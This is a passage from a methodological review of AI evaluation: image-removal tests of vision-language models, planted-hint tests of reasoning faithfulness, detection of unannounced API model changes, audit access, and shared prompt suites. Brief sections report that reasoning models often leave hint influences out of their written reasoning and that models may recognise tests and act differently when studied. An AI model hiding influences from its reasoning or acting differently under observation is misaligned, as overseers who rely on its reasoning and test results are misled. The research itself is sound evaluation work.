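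Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model draws on hidden patterns in a benchmark when it behaves as if an image were there, and stops doing so when it is explicitly guessing. That may be right, but besides telling the model that the image was missing, the new instruction asked for a written reason and contradicted an earlier line telling the model to answer from the image. Benchmark designers often use a guessing prompt to find questions that don't need the picture, and whatever the explanation, this result suggests that they miss some.

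### Correcting for chance

The mirage score treats lucky guesses as accuracy that the model has kept. If $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, a fairer ratio is

$$\frac{a_{\text{without}} - c}{a_{\text{with}} - c}.$$

If a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them on four-option questions, the uncorrected ratio is 75%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores lowers it to 35/55, or 64%. Yes/no questions, which make up VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, distort the ratio more. A model that scores 75% on them with the images could retain two-thirds of its accuracy without the images by guessing at random.

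Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to make the correction for three of the benchmarks. MicroVQA, which covers microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, which covers medical cases, have five options per question, while this version of MMMU-Pro has four.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
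| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
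| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The average share kept falls from 63% to 47%, which is still high for tests of vision, so the main finding holds. But the counts contradict the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 points to a score of 32.1% on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The claim could hold only if these counts come from a different run.

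Chance also affects B-Clean, the paper's proposed remedy. B-Clean runs all the candidate models without images, deletes every question that at least one of them gets right, and compares the models on the rest. With three models, it deleted 74 to 77% of each benchmark. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^3 = 58\%$ of questions, so B-Clean would delete about that share even of a benchmark whose questions all require the image.

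Scores fell on most of the cleaned sets, and GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. By construction, a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the cleaned set, so the text may still have been leading GPT-5.1 to the same wrong options. Errors in the answer key could have a similar effect. Cleaning also swapped second and third place on two benchmarks, but the final gaps were 1.1 and 2.0 points on about 430 and 510 questions, which could easily be chance.

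### When removing the picture does destroy performance

By contrast, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that seven open models scored much lower without images. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture, the models scored 94–98% with images and 50–57% without. On MME, another set of yes/no questions, their scores fell from 79–92% to 50–56%.

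Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% on POPE with images and 50% without them, which is no better than chance. The uncorrected ratio of these scores gives a mirage score of 52%, which would have hidden this collapse.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from differences in their questions. "Is there a baseball glove in the picture?" gives almost no clue to its answer, whereas a medical question may describe a patient's history and symptoms before it mentions the scan. Lan and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, A-OKVQA, whose four-option questions require general knowledge about a scene. Without images, the same models scored 38 to 51%. These scores are above the 25% expected by chance, though the paper describes them as near chance, and Qwen3-VL-32B kept 40% of its above-chance accuracy.

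Results also depend on the model. Asadi and colleagues tested much stronger models, with reasoning turned on, and a model that knows more medicine can deduce more from a case description. But strong models don't always do well without images. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, removed the images from PoVisLE, a benchmark of Polish culture and language. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and two large open models lost 32 to 48 points. Their accuracy on yes/no questions fell to about 50%, and none got more than about 12% of the open-ended questions right. The team had already rewritten or dropped questions that models could answer from the text, so the low scores are partly a result of that screening.

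Claude Sonnet 5's multiple-choice score fell to 4%, while the best open model still scored 29%. A model had to be right under every rotation of the options, so guessing would score less than 1%. Claude may have had fewer clues, or it may have declined to answer more often. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, so it makes sense to count refusals separately in any removal test.

Kołos and colleagues also removed the question and kept the picture and the answer options. Multiple-choice accuracy was still 40 to 56%, compared with 45 to 66% for the full items. Often the right option was the one that fitted the picture. A team that removed only the pictures would have wrongly concluded that the benchmark was sound.

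### Changing what the picture shows

Lan and colleagues also edited pictures instead of removing them. They took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and altered only the object each question asked about. When its pixels were blacked out, the models still answered "yes" 67 to 94% of the time. This isn't clearly a mistake, since a glove-shaped black area at the end of a player's arm is decent evidence of a glove.

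Replacing the object with something unrelated is a cleaner test because the correct answer becomes "no". Six models still answered "yes" to between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the questions. They had answered "yes" at least 93% of the time before the change, so the object clearly influenced them, but so did the rest of the scene. The edits also narrowed the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", often without changing the answer.

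Some benchmarks use pictures that contradict common expectations. One part of *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of generated images that differ in one fact, such as a laboratory with a microscope in one image and a toaster in the other. The model is asked whether each object is visible in each image, and it gets credit only if all four answers are right. Six frontier models scored between 0 and 10%, where random answers would score 6%. The other parts include furry mugs, chairs with five legs, and questions that the image can't answer, such as what is inside a closed box. Average scores over all four parts ranged from 17.8% to 31.3%.

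These figures don't estimate how often models ignore pictures. The team kept an item only if Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed it, which guarantees a low score for that model and probably lowers the scores of models that make similar mistakes. The commercial models also had only 8 to 16 tokens for each reply, and unreadable replies counted as wrong. The all-or-nothing scoring gives zero both to a model that answers "yes" to everything and to one that never detects the toaster, although only the second is following its expectations. Publishing the four answers separately would distinguish these two cases.

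*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared generated pictures of unlikely things, such as a burning ice cube, with ordinary ones. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models that are now old, scored 60% on the unlikely pictures and 86% on the ordinary ones, while people scored 96% on the unlikely ones. The models' expectations may have overridden the visual input, but unusual objects may also be harder to recognise. When the pictures were replaced with random noise, the models still got over 95% of the ordinary common-sense questions right on average, so a high score on those questions is no evidence that a model used the picture.

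A conflict test is easier to interpret if the tester first establishes which source contains the answer. To build *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if a checking model could answer it from the picture but not the caption, or vice versa. This removed three-quarters of the candidates. They then added the irrelevant source and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. Adding an irrelevant caption made 3.4% of correct picture-based answers wrong for InternVL3-8B and 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Other text of the same length caused fewer errors, so the caption's content mattered as well as its length.

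In *MoGround*, irrelevant pictures caused almost no errors on text-based questions, but those questions were so easy that every model got at least 99% of them right. On a harder set, pictures distracted four of the seven models more than captions did, and captions were more distracting for only two. Uneven difficulty can therefore make one source, in this case text, look dominant. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) is another hand-curated dataset for studying how surrounding context affects a model's answers.

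### Planted hints and written reasoning

The same method can be used without images. In a planted-hint test, the tester asks a question, then asks it again with a clue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C more often with the remark than without it, the hint influenced its answer. The tester then checks whether the hint appears in the model's written reasoning, because anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their reasoning will miss an influence that never appears there.

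Chen and colleagues ran a prominent test of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 as little as 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including flattery, file metadata and information the model shouldn't have. How often the models acknowledged hints varied with their architecture, their training and the kind of hint, so a single figure for all reasoning models would be misleading.

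The rate also depends on how testers count switches. Suppose a model changes its answer on 12% of four-option questions when it is asked them again unchanged, and moves to each of the other three options equally often. It will then switch to the hinted option by chance on 4% of questions. If the hint causes a switch on another 10%, the tester will count 14 switches per hundred questions. A model that acknowledged the hint every time it caused a switch would appear to do so in only 10 of 14 cases, or 71%.

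*CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this with a stricter design. Its hints always suggest a wrong answer, and it includes only questions that the model got right without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. An LLM judge then decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, so the judge's errors can again affect the results.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning that omits the hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful. A model could describe several steps accurately and leave out one influence, which would make the reasoning incomplete but not made up. That distinction seems fair, but a supervisor looking for the missing influence still wouldn't find it in the reasoning. When a provider withholds the reasoning text, outside testers can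 still measure whether a hint changes the answer, but not whether the reasoning mentions it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a small model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They took questions the model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning (changing a 2 to a 7, for instance), deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. A wrong final answer suggests that the model followed the altered step.

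Gemma-2-9B went wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kinds of alteration differed between the datasets, but the rate also rose with difficulty within MMLU, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The model apparently reached the answer to easy questions whatever the text contained, but relied more on the text for hard ones.

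Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of alteration, which understates how much the kind of alteration mattered. On multi-step arithmetic, altered numbers led to errors 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for misleading statements. On object counting, which comes from the same difficult collection, altered numbers led to errors 16.2% of the time. The difficulty scale gives multi-step arithmetic its own level, so some of what counts as difficulty may be specific to that task.

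The trend was also weaker when people relabelled a random sample, with rates of 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard. An LLM judge classified whether the model had silently ignored the bad step or noticed and corrected it, but the classifications depended largely on the judge's instructions. Across four versions of those instructions, the share of the same replies classified as "silent" ranged from 4% to 89%.

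The third model in the study, a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, went wrong less often, and its failure rate did not follow the order of difficulty, so the pattern may not hold for current reasoning models. Jia and Mu also acknowledge that the method tests only whether the written steps constrain the answer, not whether they describe the computation behind it. A model that ignores an altered step may have solved the problem internally and then accurately described how it did so.

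### Can tests from outside reveal a mechanism?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) argues that evaluators need to look inside the model. The researchers trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into database queries. Only one copy was given the database's schema, which lists its table and column names, during training. The requests used synonyms for the column names, so a model should need the schema to get the names right. Yet on new requests, the copy trained without schemas got 93.5% of the names right, against 99.1% for the other copy. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that both had learned the task.

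The researchers then used activation patching to check whether each copy had a consistent internal step for reading the schema. The copy trained with schemas passed on 76% of examples, and the other copy passed on 59%.

More generally, if two mechanisms produce the same output for every input a tester tries, those tests cannot tell them apart. For example, Salazar and colleagues found two routes from picture to answer, and both can lead to the same correct answer.

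However, the database experiment also includes an outside test that separates the two models better than patching did. When Habibi and colleagues withheld the schema, the model trained with it fell from 99.1% to 40.4% accuracy on names, while the other model scored 93.5%. The gap was 53 points, compared with 17 for patching. The experiment is a good argument against relying on plain accuracy, but not against pathway tests.

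It does expose a weakness in these tests, though. Adding the schema for the copy that had never been given one cut its share of exactly correct queries from 72.1% to 10.4%, even though the schema only added useful information. An unfamiliar prompt layout can evidently reduce accuracy greatly by itself. This may also explain some of the other copy's large drop in accuracy. To find out how much, a tester would need a control, such as an irrelevant schema in the usual place.

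Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend outside tests in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They argue that changing a prompt is a causal intervention, just as changing an activation is, but at a different level. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Prompts are best suited to studying what the system computes, and model internals to studying the physical parts. Both can provide evidence about the procedure.

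Their best example is a study by McCoy and colleagues of shift ciphers, which replace each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. A general procedure for shifting letters should work for any number, so the outputs alone are evidence that the model wasn't using such a procedure. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2025) similarly proposes studying AI agents by observing and perturbing what they do.

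There is evidence that language models can recognise tests, so being studied may change their behaviour. This makes it hard to rely on the absence of such observer effects, which Holtzman and Tan count as an advantage of language models.

Internal evidence also has problems. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that patching can put a model into states it wouldn't normally reach, and the copy that had never seen a schema still passed more than half of their checks. An outside tester can show that the answer depended on the photograph by replacing it, and can reject any proposed procedure that predicts a different answer from the one the model gave. But if two procedures predict the same answers, the tester needs either a new input on which their predictions differ or access to the model's internals to choose between them.

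## Observing deployed services: what changes without the tester knowing

Rewording tests and pathway tests compare answers from different requests, on the assumption that the same system produced them all. Testers can ensure this when they run a model on their own computers, but not when they send requests to a provider, which may change the model, its hidden instructions or the machines it runs on while keeping the same name.

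### What can change behind the same name

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These normally fluctuate around a stable average, so a lasting jump suggests that something has changed. They found 37 jumps, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay fixed. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

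Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one of these changes matched an entry in the provider's public changelog. Together AI had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model, on 29 January.

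A new system prompt can change behaviour while the model stays the same. In 2025, Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In April 2026, Anthropic told the model in Claude Code, its programming tool, to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. LeadDev reported that this measurably reduced coding quality and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later. A stricter safety filter could also lower a test score if the tester marks blocked requests as wrong answers.

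Routing determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

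Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misrouting is also hard to detect from an average score. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 points, misrouting 16% of requests would lower the overall score by 3.2 points, and misrouting 0.8% would lower it by 0.16 points. For comparison, the standard error of a 500-item test is about 2 points at 70% accuracy.

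Reasoning settings can change too. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Later that month, a bug made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), these changes and the April system prompt affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. The model's weights and the developer interface were unaffected, so a tester using that interface would have noticed nothing, while one using Claude Code might have concluded that the model had got worse.

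Providers can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with less precision. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. They detected differences in the outputs of 11 endpoints. Quantization, watermarks and faulty settings are all possible reasons. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

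Answers can vary even when the provider changes nothing, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size can vary with how many other people are using the service, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. In 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab traced run-to-run variation to these changes in batch size and proposed software whose results don't depend on it.

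At temperature zero, such a tiny difference matters only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. But once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer can diverge. These near-ties are easy to find. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues sent up to 2,000 one-token prompts, three times each, to 131 endpoints at temperature zero. At 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced more than one first word.

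The effect on a benchmark score may still be small. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed another team's data on five models, each run ten times on each of eight benchmark tasks at temperature zero. Accuracy varied between runs for every model on every task, but far less than it varied between tasks.

### Asking the same questions again and again

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark cheap enough to run daily, at less than $50 for a full run. Its 11 suites contain 102 tests (105 by another count in the paper), such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a cipher or counting the clothes in a wardrobe. The published results cover 16 models from seven providers from 17 to 31 August 2026, though five of the models are scheduled to run less often than daily to save money.

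Every model's score fluctuated, often by enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 72%, but Sol was ahead on 17 August and GPT-5.5 was ahead on 23 and 26 August. No model's score consistently rose or fell.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release. They ran each test only once on any given day, so their design can't distinguish such changes from ordinary run-to-run variation. Suppose two unchanging models differ by one percentage point in true accuracy. On a fifth of the 102 tests, each model has a 50% chance of passing, and on the rest its results never vary. Each daily score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the weaker model would score higher on more than a third of days.

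The scoring method could also change scores for reasons unrelated to ability. GardenBench counts any reply that takes more than five minutes as a failure, so a busy server can lower a model's score. Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of tasks. GardenBench also fails correct answers that include extra text, which Anthropic's models often added.

The most suggestive case is a trial run in which GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and scored lower the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since its release. A change could explain the drop, but a record score is usually followed by a lower one even when the model stays the same. Several runs on each day would have made it easier to tell whether the drop was due to chance.

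Żatuchin's Dice Roll protocol is mainly about how many such repeats a study needs. It separates four sources of variation: sampling, wording, choice of model, and version changes over time. The researcher runs a pilot of about ten repeats, then uses it to calculate how many the full study needs. The evidence comes mainly from the same group's five earlier studies of which brands models recommend, with about 190,000 observations. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that uses the protocol in a commercial product.

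In one of those studies, three models answered 250 different questions five times each. A single run was enough to distinguish the questions reliably, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.84. In another, Gemini answered five versions of a question about gifts, each with a different recipient. Even with five runs of each version, the coefficient was only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. Prompts that produce similar answers, as paraphrases usually do, need many more runs to tell apart than prompts that produce very different ones. In simulations, detecting even a large difference between two prompts 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs of each.

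An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew them because the reliability figures behind them came from synthetic data.

The protocol also includes tests for drift, but the group's own check covered only 36 minutes and found none. Drift did appear in a dataset from Motoki and colleagues, in which ChatGPT answered the Political Compass Test 100 times under each of five personas. For 16% of the combinations of question and persona, the answers in the first 50 rounds differed detectably from those in the last 50. The same comparison showed no drift in 180 combinations that used politically neutral questions. A researcher who had tried one wording in the early rounds and another in the later ones could have mistaken the drift in the political answers for an effect of wording.

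### Checking whether two services run the same model

A daily benchmark detects only changes that affect its score. Comparing the outputs themselves can reveal much smaller ones. Gao and colleagues collected about ten replies per prompt from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. If both run the same model, two replies from different sources should match about as closely as two from the same source. The test statistic is

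$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)],$$

where $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are replies from the trusted copy, $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ are replies from the endpoint, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt agree. The result is zero if the two sources give every reply with the same probability. To check whether a larger value could be chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

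In simulations, this test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%. It did much worse on the mildest compression, from 32 to 16 bits. Each audit of a live endpoint cost less than a dollar, but hourly checks would cost an estimated $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

The single-letter test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* would cost about $0.14 a year, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. But it needs token probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

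The later method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. Suppose an update raises the score of one of them by 0.01. Ignoring all other tokens, its probability becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01/T}}.$$

At temperature 1, the more likely answer has a probability of 50.25%, too close to even for anyone to notice. At temperature 0.001, its probability is 99.995%, so the other answer almost never appears. Once the tester has found five such prompts, a check needs only three replies to each. In laboratory tests, the method had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the test from Gao and colleagues at the same cost. But it depends on a temperature close to zero, which OpenAI and Anthropic no longer allow on some of their models, and the team tried it only on cheap endpoints.

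A dishonest provider might recognise a test and send it to the genuine model, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their queries to look like normal use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method from Gao and colleagues to three unofficial resellers and reported that the "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" sold by one of them differed from the official versions on maths and science questions. Passing the test would not have proved these models genuine, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester sampled.

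### When a change over time looks like prompt sensitivity

Suppose a tester tries wording A in March and wording B in June, and the scores are 74% and 70%. If $w$ is the effect of the wording and $t$ the effect of the date, the difference is

$$\bar Y_{A,\text{March}} - \bar Y_{B,\text{June}} = (w_A - w_B) + (t_{\text{March}} - t_{\text{June}}) + \text{noise}.$$

Either the wording or the date could explain the four points. More items and repeats would reduce the noise but could not show which explanation is right.

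If changes arrive at random at a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing at least once in three months. Eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days imply a higher rate, which raises that chance to about 45%. Some providers may be more stable, since the log-probability study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring.

The best remedy is to send wordings A and B in random order during the same period. Changes over time, including faults that last only a few hours, then affect both about equally and mostly cancel out. Starting a new conversation for each request should limit the effect of sticky routing.

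If the wordings must be tested months apart, a fixed control prompt can help. The tester sends the same wording C in March and June and subtracts any change in its score from the difference between the other two wordings. If C also fell by four points, the apparent effect of wording disappears. But the correction adds noise. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the corrected difference, which uses four scores, has one of 4 points. The correction also assumes that the update affected all three wordings equally, which is wrong if it made the model better at handling one of them.

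Interleaving won't separate the effects of wording and model if the service chooses a model according to the prompt. The tester would correctly measure how the service responds to rewording, but part of the difference would come from switching models.

Good records make it easier to find the cause of a change. In *Measuring a scaffold from inside*, Dobson (2026) stores the model's name and the exact version of the surrounding software with each test run, to help distinguish faults in the model from faults in the software. Dates also matter, because Together AI's redirect left the requested name unchanged. Settings are easy to lose. One of the group's manuscripts gives a temperature of 0.3 for the gift questions and another gives 0.7, and Żatuchin could not establish which was right because the data files don't include the temperature.

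### The case for more than black-box access

Testers who take these precautions can detect that something changed, but often can't tell what it was. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's internals and to information about how its developer built and deployed it.

They argue partly that testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so good results on those inputs are weak evidence about the rest. Access to a model's internals doesn't remove this limit, but it allows a more efficient search, for instance by calculating which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a failure. It also lets auditors train the model further to see whether harmful abilities can be brought out easily. Such access matters much more for testing a claim that a model will never do something than for estimating its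 average accuracy on ordinary questions.

Casper and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't study the parts of a system separately. The Claude Code and Grok incidents support this point, since users saw worse or stranger answers and had no direct way to tell whether the model or its instructions had changed. Testing the whole service is reasonable for consumer protection, because that is what people use, but the result describes the service only as it was during the test.

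Another premise is that outputs can mislead auditors about why a model behaves as it does. The limits of pathway tests support this, but activation patching also has limits, so the premise is a better reason to use both kinds of evidence than to replace one with the other.

The main practical objection to giving auditors full access is security, because stolen weights can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues answer that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk. For example, an auditor could work on the developer's premises without being able to copy the weights. Fixing several of the errors described above also requires much less than full access.

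| Form of access | Error it removes or reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Sampling noise in one-token answers | Rounding differences, and variation in long reasoning |
| A pinned model version | Planned model updates | Changes to servers, software or numerical precision |
| The hidden system prompt | Confusion between the model and its instructions | Filters and routing |
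| Records of how the provider served each request | Undetected routing, reasoning and compression changes | Reliance on the provider's records |
| Secure access to the weights and serving software | Drift, routing and compression, plus batching effects with suitable software | Differences between the tested copy and the live service |

Even with secure access to the weights, auditors therefore can't be sure that the service people use matches the copy they examine. Cryptographic proofs could show that the audited model produced a given answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. It takes less computation to compare the copy's outputs with those of the live service, using a test like the one from Gao and colleagues, and to repeat the comparison for as long as anyone relies on the audit.

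## Shared prompt suites: what exists and what comparable results require

Testers can't stop a provider from changing its service, but they can agree on the choices they control. A prompt suite fixes those choices in advance, so two teams that get different scores at least know they ran the same test. Existing suites standardize items and scoring software well but wording less well, and most include only one wording of each question.

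### What the main suites fix

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes a framework that puts datasets into a standard format, reaches different providers' models through one interface and lets readers inspect each prompt and reply. The software supports several prompting methods, but its public leaderboards typically use one fixed prompt setup for all models, so they usually don't show how a model would have scored with another prompt.

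A shared suite needs long-term maintenance as well as a good design. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026 and will not add features or leaderboard results. Models released since then won't appear on the leaderboards, and old tests may break when providers change their interfaces.

VHELM extends HELM to vision-language models. For its first version in May 2024, Lee, Mai and colleagues tested six models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets (*The First Steps to Holistic Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*). They scored multiple-choice questions by letter. For open questions, they stripped capitals, punctuation, articles and extra spaces from the reply and the reference answer, then required an exact match, so "a mug" matches "mug" but "a coffee mug" doesn't.

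The only open model, IDEFICS 2, came first on one of the open-question sets and last on the multiple-choice set. The multiple-choice set requires more specialist knowledge, which probably explains part of the difference, but exact matching also favours models that answer in few words. Lee and colleagues published every prompt and reply, so anyone can rescore the replies to check how much the scoring method contributed.

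The research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, the testing program that *Brittlebench* extends. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) released version 0.4.12 in May (*lm-evaluation-harness*). A preview of version 0.5.0 adds named prompt formats (EleutherAI, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*). EleutherAI supplies four: lettered options, unlabelled options, a written reply containing a letter, and a free-form answer after step-by-step reasoning. A user can switch between them by adding one word to the command.

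Each format has its own scorer, so switching formats changes both the prompt and the scoring. If the score then falls, the tester can't tell whether the new prompt led to more wrong answers or the new scorer missed correct ones. Hua and colleagues' results show how large the scorer's effect can be. The first two formats also require token probabilities, so most testers of commercial models can use only the other two.

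According to EleutherAI, users of the harness also choose the system prompt and whether to apply a chat template, which adds the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Two teams can therefore send different prompts and still truthfully report that they ran the same benchmark on the harness. Publishing the full command and the version number would reveal the difference.

OLMES specifies the prompt in more detail. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced it in 2024 because researchers were scoring the same models on the same benchmarks in different ways, and Ai2 said claims about the best model often weren't reproducible as a result. Ai2's *OLMES LLM Evaluation Standard (v0.1)* includes a standard question layout and preselected worked examples for each task. Small base models often can't handle lettered options, so OLMES scores each model both with and without them and keeps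 the better result. This adds a little model-specific tuning to an otherwise uniform test.

| Suite | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboards | Datasets, scoring and usually one prompt setup | How scores change under other prompts |
| VHELM, first version | Datasets, prompts without examples, matching rules | Other wordings, and correct answers phrased differently |
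| Evaluation Harness | Task definitions, named formats and their scorers | Choice of format, system prompt and chat template |
| OLMES | Layout, worked examples and treatment of options | Other wordings |
| *Brittlebench* | 15 alterations for any text benchmark in the harness | Run-to-run variation, and wordings by real users |

### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft gives advice on method but doesn't supply a set of prompts. It tells evaluators to quantify uncertainty and to avoid claims broader than the benchmark supports (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

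NIST's AI 800-2 draft discusses prompt sensitivity and acknowledges that the usual statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, but it treats the number of repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, along with tests of equivalent rephrasings. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which AI agents often coped with real software faults but had trouble with trivial changes of phrasing. A small early difference has more chances to grow over an agent's many steps than in a one-letter answer, but the case for repeated runs applies to both.

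The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, followed with its own guidance in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators score every model by the same rules, but decide how far to standardize prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. This distinction between scoring and prompting is sensible, and it explains why no single rule about prompts has won general acceptance.

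The guidance excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as tests of honesty and sycophancy, although the effects of rewording are hardest to interpret in these tests.

NIST has also begun to run tests itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) keeps the test data hidden and applies the same metrics to every model that developers submit, according to its July road map (NIST, 2026). The *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all combining text and images: reading measurements of quantum dots (641 trials), checking genetic variants (10,000 trials) and recognising public safety events (3,000 trials).

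The first results, in NIST's *AITE Test Results*, cover one example model and include 95% intervals. On the genetics test, the model's average error rate was 0.56 (interval 0.55 to 0.57). If that figure is the plain average of the two kinds of error, guessing would score 0.50, so the model did slightly worse than chance. A reader could easily miss this because the table gives no chance baseline.

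### A small fixed prompt set

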